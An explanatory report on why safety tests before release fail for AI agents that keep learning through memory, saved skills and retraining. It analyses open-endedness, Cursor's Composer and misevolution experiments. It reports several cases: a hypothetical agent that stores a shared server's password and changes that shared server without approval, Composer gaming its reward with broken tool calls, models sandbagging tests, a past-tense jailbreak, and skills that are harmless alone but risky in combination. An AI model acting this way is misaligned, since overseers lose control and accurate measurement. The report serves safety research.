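# Safety evaluation of AI systems that gain new capabilities after deployment through open-ended learning

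## Which AI systems keep gaining capabilities after release?

Most current AI products are built on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue a given text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its response to an input, store what it has learned, and developers normally stop changing them before they release the product. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web and keep records from one task to the next. Many agents keep changing after release because they store what they have done and use it later. A few products also retrain the weights on what their users do. Open-ended systems differ most from the ordinary model, because their designers want them to keep producing new things that people can still learn from. Safety testers mostly examine a system before release,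 and their results hold for as long as the system stays the same.

In this invented example, a coding agent works on one company's software project, and its model's weights stay fixed throughout. In the first week, the agent fails to run the project's tests because they need a database that nobody has started. An engineer explains this, and the agent saves a note in its memory file to start the database first. In the second week, it reads that note at the beginning of every task. After typing the same six commands a dozen times, it writes a short script that runs all six and saves it in a folder of tools. In the third week, a task involves a server that several teams share, so the agent adds an option to the script for choosing the database and saves the new version with the server's password inside. By the fourth week, it has saved a routine for a whole class of jobs, in which it alters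 the database, runs the script and, if the tests pass, applies the change to the shared server.

On the first day, an engineer asked the agent for a small change to a table, and the agent asked how to run the tests. Four weeks later, the agent responded to the same request by completing the change on a machine that other people depend on, even though its model had exactly the same weights. This happened without an attack on the agent, and without anyone approving the routine as a whole.

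### The four parts of agent state

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes an agent at any moment by its state, which is everything that persists and shapes its later behavior. The state has four parts: weights, memory, tools and skills, and workflow. The invented coding agent changed all of them except the weights, but there are real systems that change each of the four.

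Some AI systems keep learning after release through changes to their weights, but more do so by storing memories. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Anthropic's assistant Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and consults it much as it would an attached file, without changing its weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer.

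The standard example of a system that accumulates skills is Voyager, a research agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes the next task, writes a program for it, and improves the program through further prompting. Once Voyager verifies that the program works, it adds the program to a library, where later, more complicated programs can call it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) cites Voyager as an early case of self-improvement without any change to the model's weights.

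Workflow covers the order of steps, the standing rules, and the division of labor where several agents work together. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, relay a report about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioral instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting drift in its behavior for two weeks. They cite only one report for this, so the details deserve some caution. They also note that OpenClaw users can install "Self-Evolve" skills that let an agent rewrite its configuration, prompts and memory without asking.

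An update to any of these parts follows roughly the same course. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the agent carries out a task and leaves a trace of what it did, and some source of feedback scores the result. The agent, or software around it, uses the trace and feedback to propose changes, selects one or none, and saves any selected change to the state from which the next task will start. Selection involves judging separately whether a change is useful and whether the agent has permission to keep it and use it more widely. The coding agent's test script was useful because it worked, but no step in the story checked whether the script was allowed to contain a shared server's password.

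*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into changes to the model and changes to the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Retraining the model is slower, but it consolidates a gain and spreads it over many tasks. Changes to the scaffold take effect faster and are easier to reverse. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The paper therefore leaves memory out of its account of continual learning, the usual name for a model's learning during deployment.

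Deleting the coding agent's first note in week four would achieve nothing, because the script and the routine that grew out of it would remain. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on repairing things that develop from an earlier change in this way. Reversing a change to the scaffold is easy for someone who knows which change to reverse and what has since built on it.

### What "open-ended" means

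An agent that keeps getting better at one company's database tasks will eventually run out of things to learn, whereas an open-ended system would not. Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended, from the standpoint of a given observer, if the artifacts it produces are both novel and learnable. Most of the recent safety literature starts from this definition. An artifact can be anything the system makes, such as a program, a design, a game strategy or a new version of an agent. The observer is whoever, or whatever, tries to predict the next artifact from earlier ones.

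Both conditions depend on how well the observer can predict the system's artifacts. The artifacts are novel if, however much the observer has learned by a given day, the system will later produce something harder to predict from that knowledge than what came before. They are learnable if seeing more of the history always improves the observer's predictions.

An open-ended system has to keep producing output that is both new and learnable to an observer. A television showing static is not open-ended. Every frame differs from every earlier one, but a viewer soon learns the only pattern, that any dot is as likely to be on as off, and after that the static is no longer new. Switching the television repeatedly to random, unrelated channels doesn't make it open-ended either, because each switch brings a surprise but the channels already seen don't help the viewer guess the next one, so the viewer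 never improves.

The definition includes an observer because whether a sequence is surprising or instructive depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs one aircraft after another. A mouse may find the designs new but cannot learn from them. An alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them all and find none of them new. A student of aerospace engineering would find them new and learn from them, so the system is open-ended for that student. The observer also determines what counts as interesting by deciding which features of an artifact are worth predicting.

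On this definition, if a system's products grow too complicated for people to follow, they stop being learnable for people, and the system stops being open-ended to a human observer even if it keeps producing them. It might still be open-ended to a more capable machine. Hughes and colleagues therefore insist that the human observer must take priority for safety purposes.

The idea of open-ended learning is older than language models. It is modeled on biological evolution, which has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years, and it was first explored in artificial life, the study of simulated worlds in which digital creatures compete and reproduce. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, recount how researchers built worlds such as Tierra, Avida and Geb, hoping to set off an explosion of complexity. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of statistics to measure whether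 one had occurred. Geb later passed the most demanding version of the test, but its creatures visibly fell far short of nature, so the measure may have missed something. Stanley and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty is that what counts as an innovation depends on a viewpoint. Bicycle gears, for example, are an innovation only in a world with hills, and only for somebody who wants to climb them.

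Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman also applied the idea outside the simulated worlds, with an algorithm they named novelty search. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps the candidates that score best on a goal, such as the robots that walk farthest. Novelty search ignores the goal and keeps the candidates whose behavior differs most from anything seen so far. Starting from two-legged simulated robots that could not walk, it produced robots that, on average, walked significantly better than those from a search that selected for walking. The usual explanation is that good solutions often develop from intermediate forms that score badly, which a search for high scores discards. The result is a safety concern because it means that a system can acquire an ability nobody was aiming for.

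Novelty search still needed a person to specify which differences in behavior to count, because most differences are trivial. Hughes and colleagues think language models can supply this missing judgment. Because these models are trained on so much human writing, they can propose sensible variations on an existing artifact and guess passably which ones people would find interesting.

### A scale from static to open-ended

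Sheth and colleagues place AI systems on a continuum, which is more useful than dividing them into systems that learn and systems that do not. At one end is the bare language model, with fixed weights and no record of earlier conversations. Hughes and colleagues argue that such a model cannot be open-ended to an observer who can learn its training data, because that data is finite and the model's outputs must eventually stop surprising the observer. It can still look open-ended to a person, because it covers far more than one person can remember. They concede that developers do retrain models on new data, and that a model may recombine ideas within a long prompt in ways that an outside check could confirm as new and valid.

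Chen and colleagues call an agent stateful if it preserves memory or files across turns, adaptive if it updates them from experience, and self-evolving if it makes those updates during its own operation and its later behavior changes as a result. A chatbot that looks up answers in an unchanging collection of documents is near the static end of this range, however large the collection. The coding agent in the opening example is self-evolving.

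Some research systems meet the definition of open-endedness within a narrow domain. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, kept finding strategies in training that surprised experts, who improved by studying them. POET generates simulated obstacle courses together with the agents that must cross them, and sometimes moves an agent from one course to another. Agents moved this way eventually master courses that direct training on those courses could not solve. AdA learned to play games in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the task space and of the agent's neural network. POET would also stop producing anything new once its agents could cross every terrain its designers had made possible.

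The far end of the scale is a system that is open-ended across domains and has no foreseeable limit. Hughes and colleagues called this goal elusive in 2024. Coding agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have since made some progress toward it.

A system's place on this scale indicates how quickly a description of the system goes out of date, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the system can do. Although POET is far more open-ended than the coding agent with the server password, nothing POET produces leaves the simulation.

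### What is in use in late 2026

AI systems that gain capabilities through memory, saved skills and self-written instructions are in everyday use. In July 2026, Ren and colleagues described self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Systems whose weights change after release are much rarer. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that the parameters of deployed language models typically remain fixed. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which the weight changes that teach a neural network something new tend to overwrite what it knew before. Another is that if every piece of feedback altered a model, people could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users might in time erase its original training, according to Transformer.

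Cursor keeps training its coding agent, Composer, after release. Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version. They convert users' reactions into rewards, numbers that mark a response as better or worse, and use these to adjust all the model's weights. They then test whether the adjusted model has become significantly worse at anything, and release it if the results are good. One cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer may work with several versions in a day. In a trial that compared versions on live users, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor trains its Tab model, which suggests the next few words of code, in a similar way. Rolling out a version of Tab and gathering data for the next step takes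 an hour and a half to two hours.

Cursor's Composer model learns from user interaction after deployment, though each version stays fixed while it serves users. Cursor still trains, tests and then releases each version, but the cycle takes hours instead of months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that deployed models do not learn from user interaction, which is wrong as a general statement because Composer does.

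*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a review of the later Composer 2.5, rated it as a rival in coding to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded. Composer 2.5 was still in service on November 5, 2026, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in it, but the notice doesn't show that the five-hour cycle still runs. Other products may work similarly. Radical Ventures reports that the AI company Writer's models periodically incorporate recent insights into their weights, but this is weak evidence because Radical Ventures is an investor in Writer.

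Models that adjust their weights continuously, without a separate training run, are still at the research stage. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model, and the small network updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Google's Nested Learning method lets some layers of a model update immediately while others stay stable. Its test model, HOPE, has at most 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the computer scientist Bing Liu told the publication Transformer that it probably just forgets a little less. Sheth and colleagues describe fully open-ended systems as "not yet widely deployed".

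### What a test before release certifies

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer or an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, tests a fixed version of a system before the public can use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes four steps: testers receive a model, run their tests, and report on its abilities and risks, and the developer then decides whether to release it. For a hypothetical coding assistant, testers might check whether it will write malware, how much it can help someone exploit a known security flaw, and whether the code it writes is secure by default. For more serious dangers, such as biological weapons, experts give the model increasingly sophisticated requests and measure how much it actually helps. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and the reliability of the results depends on how well testers do it.

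The report covers one version of the system, with the memory, tools and instructions it had on the day of testing. This is enough for a frozen model until its next update. Some of the results would still apply to the coding agent in the opening example, because its underlying model is the same in week four as in week one. But testers who saw the agent with an empty memory and an empty tool folder would not have seen what it does with a saved password and a routine for changing live servers.

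Such tests look for both capabilities, which are things the system can do, and propensities, which are things it tends to do. If CodeBot refuses to write malware, the refusal is evidence about its propensity but doesn't show whether it could write malware if it tried. Either can also change without the other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines CodeBot learning from its users for six months. Its capability grows as it learns how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It also learns to refuse less, because users push back when it refuses and mostly turn out to have honest purposes. This change in propensity would matter even if CodeBot had learned nothing new about malware.

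CodeBot is fictional, but Composer's propensities have shifted in practice. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded training examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls brought no penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the reward. The problem was how often Composer chose to edit, so a test of how well it can edit could easily have missed it.

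## Why does a test before release say so little about such a system?

Composer's habit of asking questions instead of making risky edits developed through retraining after release, so a tester who examined it on its first day could not have recorded the habit. Sheth and colleagues argue mathematically that open-ended systems are inherently prone to this problem. Their main point holds, but one step in the argument is wrong, and the failure they describe is milder than the one testers have most reason to fear.

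### The argument in symbols

Suppose a system produces one artifact a day, and let Aₜ be the artifact from day t. The observer is a safety tester who studies the artifacts and forms a model of what the system tends to produce. Mₜ is that model on day t. The loss, L, measures how wrong a prediction was. It is low if the artifact was roughly what the tester expected and high if it was a surprise. E is the average over all the possible outcomes of chance.

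Sheth and colleagues adopt the two conditions of Hughes and colleagues, novelty and learnability. A system is novel if, for every day t and every later day u, there is a still later day v such that

E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)]

A tester who stopped learning about the system on day 30 may predict the artifact it produces on day 90 less accurately than the one it produces on day 60, because the tester's model stays the same and only the artifact changes.

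A system is learnable if, for all days t < u < v,

E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)] > E[L(Mᵤ, Aᵥ)]

A tester who has watched the system until day 60 predicts its day 90 artifact better than one who stopped on day 30, because the extra observation changes the tester's predictive model while the artifact stays the same.

A test report written before release reflects only the tester's understanding of the system at the release date. If the system is novel, the report becomes a poorer guide to some of its later behavior. If the system is also learnable, a tester who keeps observing it will predict that behavior better than one who relies on the report. Novelty and learnability are therefore as much a reason to test repeatedly as a reason to doubt a single early test.

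To bring in safety, Sheth and colleagues let h(A) be the harm that an artifact does, which is zero or more. The tester's estimate of the risk on day t is

Rₜ(Aᵤ) = E[h(Aᵤ) | Mₜ]

This is the harm the tester expects from a future artifact, given what they know on day t. The artifact is acceptably safe if the estimate is no higher than a chosen limit, ε. Certification fails over time if there are days t < u < v for which

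Rₜ(Aᵤ) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aᵥ) > ε

In words, an artifact that the system will produce fairly soon looks safe, and one that it will produce later does not.

Novelty and learnability are defined without reference to harm, so they cannot by themselves imply this failure. A system that composed new chess problems could satisfy both inequalities indefinitely without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel condition about alignment, meaning how well artifacts match human values, does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Novelty means that a tester cannot assume later artifacts will resemble the ones already checked, but the argument also needs the premise that some of what the system could come to make is dangerous. That premise is easy to accept for a coding agent with access to live servers but hard to accept for POET.

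Under the definition, a system must also keep producing surprises forever, which no existing system is known to do. Hughes and colleagues therefore call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, about a month in AdA's case. For a product, it matters whether this horizon is longer than the period the test result is supposed to cover. If a system keeps surprising people for two years, a certificate issued on its first day will be out of date long before the surprises stop.

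### An early estimate that is low and wrong

In the failure condition, both risk estimates come from the same model, Mₜ, so the tester on day 30 already expects the day-90 artifact to be too dangerous. A careful tester would certify the system only up to day 60, and harm would follow only if someone relied on the certification after that.

The worse case is one in which the tester sees no danger on day 30 and is mistaken:

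Rₜ(Aᵥ) ≤ ε and E[h(Aᵥ)] > ε

The second average uses how often the system actually produces each artifact, whatever the tester believes. Suppose the risk limit is $1,000. The tester thinks there is a 0.5% chance that, by day 90, the coding agent will have saved a routine that wipes a shared database, at a cost of $100,000. The estimated risk is $500, so the agent passes. If the real chance is 5%, the real risk is $5,000, five times the limit, and nothing in the tester's notes on day 30 would show it.

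The two inequalities don't determine how often this happens, because a high loss can come from either uncertainty or misplaced confidence. An uncertain tester knowingly spreads probability over many possibilities. If a tester's probabilities match the real frequencies, they will sometimes set the risk too low and sometimes too high, but the errors will cancel over many cases. Only a tester who is wrongly confident of safety will consistently underestimate the risk.

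Sheth and colleagues make an error in their argument that hides this difference. They assume, correctly for the usual loss functions, that the tester gave a higher probability to an outcome with a lower loss. They then infer that if the later artifact has a higher loss on average, the tester must give it a lower probability on average. That does not follow, as a small example shows. Let the loss be the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the tester gave to whatever occurred.

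| | Day 60 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's prediction | script A 50%, script B 50% | harmless update 99%, deletion routine 1% |
| Real frequencies | script A 50%, script B 50% | harmless update 80%, deletion routine 20% |
| Average loss | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Average probability given to what occurred | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Day 90 is harder to predict by the measure that defines novelty, even though the tester gave a higher probability, on average, to what occurred. The measure uses a logarithm, so one confident mistake outweighs four good predictions. Sheth and colleagues can drop the step and still conclude that such systems are unpredictable, because the inequality about loss already expresses this. But the right-hand column also shows the worse case, in which a tester is right four times out of five and has almost ruled out the event that does the damage.

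### Running the same agent several times

A tester who follows one agent sees only one history, which is a poor basis for telling honest uncertainty from misplaced confidence. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) proposed an experiment that would help. Researchers would run an open-ended system for a fixed time, copy its entire state several times, restart each copy with a different random seed (the number a program uses to generate its random choices), and measure how far the copies drift apart. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where Stephen Jay Gould asked whether human-level intelligence would arise again if the history of life were replayed. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence on that question as nuanced.

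Observing identical copies is also how one would estimate the averages in the inequalities, as Hughes and colleagues note. A tester could give ten copies of the coding agent from day 30 the same month of tasks. If the ten tool folders end up nearly alike, a test of one copy is good evidence about the others. If only one copy has saved a script with a password in it, the tester has found a difference that no examination of the agent on day 30 could have revealed.

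The experiment has limits that matter for safety. Copies given identical tasks differ only by chance, so the experiment misses the differences that users cause between agents in real use. Close agreement isn't reassuring in itself, because all ten copies may drift in the same bad direction. Ten copies are also too few to catch rare events reliably. If an event has a one-in-twenty chance of occurring in each copy, it will be absent from all ten about 60% of the time. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed the experiment as a research direction, without results, and suggested starting with low-stakes systems.

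Ecoffet and colleagues also explain why knowing a system's design is a weak substitute for running it. They distinguish three levels of incentive. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm actually rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents come to pursue, if those agents can themselves learn. In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is closer to a guess about which conditions will produce something good. The paper compares the designer to the regulator of an economy.

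Their main illustration is biological evolution, treated as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which doesn't refer to intelligence. Humans evolved their own incentives, such as hunger, which helped them survive when food was scarce. In rich countries today, more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. An examiner who studied early humans in their own surroundings would have found nothing wrong with their appetite.

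Someone testing a system before release is in much the same position. They can inspect the explicit incentives and the agent's current tendencies in current conditions, but a tendency that is harmless where it formed can be harmful elsewhere. Composer's failure was one level higher, between what Cursor wanted and what it rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues note that divergence between the levels can also be welcome. Much of what people value, from justice to art, exists because humans stopped serving reproduction alone. A test that flagged every departure from the explicit incentives would flag welcome departures too.

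### How a passed test loses its value in use

The simplest reason is that the agent is no longer in the state that was tested. Every saved change produces a new state, and Chen and colleagues conclude that each change needs a safety check, with another whenever the agent reuses what it saved. The second check is necessary because a stored item can gain authority even if its text stays the same. An agent may store an observation as evidence, later treat it as an instruction, build that instruction into its workflow, and then let the workflow decide which tools may run. The coding agent's script for running tests gained authority in this way until it determined what happened on a shared server.

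A system's surroundings also change after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in the data a system receives, users who adapt their behavior to its outputs, and unintended uses, with Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example. These changes affect even a frozen model, but an agent that keeps learning also retains what it learns from them, so an unusual month can shape its behavior long after conditions return to normal.

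Test questions can also become too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a suite of self-contained cybersecurity tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. It timed real experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert judgment for the rest. From a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, AISI calculates a time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given likelihood. To keep results comparable, it stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes the institute as saying that without this cap, success rates are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate." A test that nearly every candidate passes cannot measure further improvement, and an agent that keeps improving after release will reach that point even if no new model is released. If the agent keeps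 memories, it may also remember the questions, so its second score would partly measure recall.

The number of possible skill combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. An agent with 20 saved skills has 190 possible pairs, while an agent with 200 has 19,900. Testers who can run 500 pairwise tests could cover every pair for the first agent but only 2.5% of the pairs for the second. The number of triples grows even faster, from 1,140 to 1,313,400. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the number of possible tool interactions makes testing before deployment inherently incomplete.

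Skills that are harmless separately can be risky together. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Safe Skills Collide*, using 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for agents. They defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities, such as reading a user's files and sending data over the network. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations. An automatic text scan of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills flagged 22.25% as completing a forbidden combination. The scan was deliberately broad, and after a human audit of 200 flagged cases, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 4% of all the pairs posed a real risk.

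If the same share applied to the agent with 200 skills, about 800 of its pairs would be risky, and 500 randomly chosen tests would find about 20 of them. Testers could instead use an automated scan to choose which pairs to test. Wang and colleagues scanned every pair in their collection to check what the skills could do together, so this kind of check can handle large numbers of pairs. Tests that run the agent and observe what it does are more limited. Even after a similar scan, the larger library would leave roughly 4,400 flagged pairs, with only 500 tests available.

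*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone may reach it together, if the capability requires two things at once and each agent has one of them. A map that records only which single ability leads to which other cannot represent this case. Testing pairs would catch it, but the same problem can arise in larger groups. Suppose one skill contains a server's password, another opens connections to the server, and a third issues deletion commands. Any two of them are harmless and would pass a pairwise test, but all three together could delete data on the server.

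Another cause is the score that a self-improving agent uses to decide which changes to keep. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which each accepted change raises the test score and lowers the true one. A program has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version solves all ten correctly but too slowly, so its test score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves one task quickly, eight slowly and one wrongly. Its test score rises to 1, so the test accepts it, but its true score falls to 9. After five such changes, the program solves five tasks quickly and gets five wrong, so both scores are 5.

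The problem in this example arises even though the agent isn't gaming its score and the test works as promised. Gaming would make it worse. Moser and colleagues prove that, with a time limit and a finite list of candidates, a program can reliably find a change that improves the timed score whenever the list contains one. The guarantee doesn't cover work that takes longer than the limit. They propose occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget, which reveals the lost abilities. It is an open question how fast the gap can grow if the agent adapts to the schedule of those checks.

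Even a test that measures the right thing makes mistakes, and mistakes add up when an agent keeps changing. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) analyzes how often a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change may let an unsafe one through. For the total risk to stay bounded over endless updates, the error rates must add up to a finite sum, which a constant rate does not. If a gate wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes, independently each time, the chance that at least one has got through is 63% after 100 unsafe proposals and approaches certainty as proposals continue. If the error rate instead shrank with the square of the number of proposals, from 1% to 0.25% to 0.11% and so on, the chance would stay below 2% forever. But the gate would have to keep getting more accurate as the agent became more complicated.

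### The evaluation gap

Some of the problem exists before an agent learns anything new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts worked on, describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before deployment and how they behave in the real world. It finds that current methods don't reliably assess what models can do or how they tend to behave.

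Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after. A model can often find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low, since models in some experiments have underperformed when tested, and some can tell a test from real use. Even a good score only weakly predicts how a model will behave with real users. In one medical study that the report cites, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in some of more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers also cannot anticipate every input. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to bypass a model's safety training.

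Models that developers retrained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This is the most telling case for systems that keep learning, because a small, well-meant change to the weights made the models worse in a way that standard tests did not detect. Cursor's check for regressions between versions of Composer could miss a similar change.

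Bengio and colleagues write mostly about models that stay fixed after release. The evaluation gap they describe is therefore only where a learning agent starts, and anything the agent saves after release can widen that gap.

### When an early test can bound later capability

The best counterargument is that testers do not need to predict what an agent will learn. If the weights stay fixed, the agent in week 40 is the same model as in week one, with different text and tools. Testers can supply good text and tools themselves, and can further train a copy of the model toward the danger that worries them. If even that copy cannot do serious harm, an agent that only accumulates notes should not be able to either. In the notation of Sheth and colleagues, if every artifact within the model's reach has a harm below ε, the risk stays below ε on every later day, however surprising the artifacts are.

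OpenAI applied this reasoning before it published the weights of its model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the most that a determined attacker could achieve with it. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The reply works if later learning only brings out what the model could already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes this distinction for training methods. Elicitation makes behavior already within the model's reach more reliable, while creation extends what the model can reach. A higher score alone does not show which has happened. Agents with fixed weights also get measurably better at their jobs, and the same ambiguity applies to them.

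There is evidence that on some tasks, extra effort eventually stops raising scores. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, every model it tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. When results level off well before testers stop, the early score is a reasonable bound on what more effort of the same kind would achieve. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines agents that carry out the later training of AI models. Agents that drew on experience used roughly 2 to 9 times as many tokens as those that did not, and this raised scores on easier benchmarks. On harder ones the gains stopped, because the agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy when the task needed a different one.

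That ceiling depends on where the agent gets its strategies. An agent working only from its own notes may never find the missing strategy, but an agent in use also receives instructions from experts, reads other people's code and installs skills written by strangers, any of which could contain it. For the early bound to hold, testers must give the model both plenty of time and the kind of help it will later receive.

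Few tests are that thorough, and shortfalls can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by the evaluation group METR showing that, on certain agent tasks, elicitation affected results far more than the version of the model did. Results also depend on how long a model is allowed to work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the published norm and repeated chances to submit answers. Many scores kept rising well past the usual stopping point, and newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets.

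AISI found that one recent model's time horizon on its cybersecurity tasks (the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time) rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising at the cutoff as a lower bound on capability, not an upper bound.

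Memory makes this mistake more serious. An agent in a test loses its work when the attempt ends, but an agent with memory can save a working script and reuse it without spending those tokens again. After six months, it may start a new task with the results of more computation than any tester could pay for. AISI observed that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. An agent can also tell which scripts are worth saving on those tasks, so an early bound is probably least reliable in programming and cybersecurity.

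Fixed weights do not in principle limit what a system with external memory can compute, either. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this for Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. On its own, a language model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and reads inputs of limited length, can distinguish only a finite number of situations. Schuurmans connected the model to an external memory through a simple program that fetches a prompt from the memory, fills in stored values, passes it to the model, and writes the values in the model's answer back into the memory, which also determines the next prompt. With suitable prompts and no change to the weights, this loop exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any algorithm given enough time and storage.

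*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) notes as a weakness that the proof needs external software to move data between model and memory, but real agents have such software anyway. It matters more that Schuurmans wrote the prompts himself. The proof shows that the model could compute anything given the right memory contents, but not whether an agent would ever find them. Similarly, testing a processor chip does not reveal what every future program will do on it, but most possible programs will never be written. The theorem rules out using fixed weights to set an absolute bound on what the system can do, but a practical bound for a narrow task over a few months is still possible.

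The early bound fails when the weights change, as Composer's do, or when the operator replaces the model with a newer one. It also covers only capability, and a model that could always delete a database but always asked first could stop asking without gaining any new ability. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examines how accumulated experience can make agents with fixed weights less safe.

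Developers do make some allowance for systems improving after a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' plans for managing severe risks, discusses one plan that includes a "safety buffer" for later improvements. It gives the company 25% on this point, with questions about which improvements the company considered and what forecasts it made to ensure that the buffer was wide enough.

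## What happens to safety when agents keep learning?

In most published experiments, agents that learn from their own work get better at it and become less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They named the problem misevolution, which means that an agent's own learning makes it less safe, without any attacker. For weights, memory, tools and workflow in turn, they chose an existing self-improvement method and examined how safely the resulting agents behaved.

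In many of these tests, a user openly asks for something harmful, and a judge, usually another language model, classifies the agent's response. The refusal rate is the share of requests the agent refuses. The attack success rate is the share it carries out. This term is used even when the "attack" is only a plain request.

### Retraining the weights

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which a language model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. A program runs the code to check the answers, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for problems of useful difficulty. Shao and colleagues compared four models already trained this way, with 7 or 14 billion weights, against the models they started from. On SALAD-Bench, a set of more than 21,000 harmful questions, the share of safe answers fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points. They also tested the two models that specialized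 in programming on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software such as spyware and ransomware. Before training, each refused about a third of these requests. Afterward, one refused 5% and the other refused a single request.

To find out when safety declined, the researchers repeated the training on two of the smaller models for 200 steps. Every 10 steps, they measured the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The share fell gradually over the whole run, so there was probably no single bad update to catch and reverse. However, they smoothed the curves, which would make any sudden drop look more gradual.

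Shao and colleagues found only ordinary coding exercises among the problems and solutions that one model had generated, so harmful training material doesn't explain the decline. They then trained a fresh copy to imitate the correct solutions, without rewards. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% before training to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for the model trained with rewards. They suggest that pressure to perform may be the main cause, but safety fell further when the rewards were removed. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that practice on harmless material can be enough to weaken a model's safety training. This is relevant to products such as Composer, which also learns from everyday programming work.

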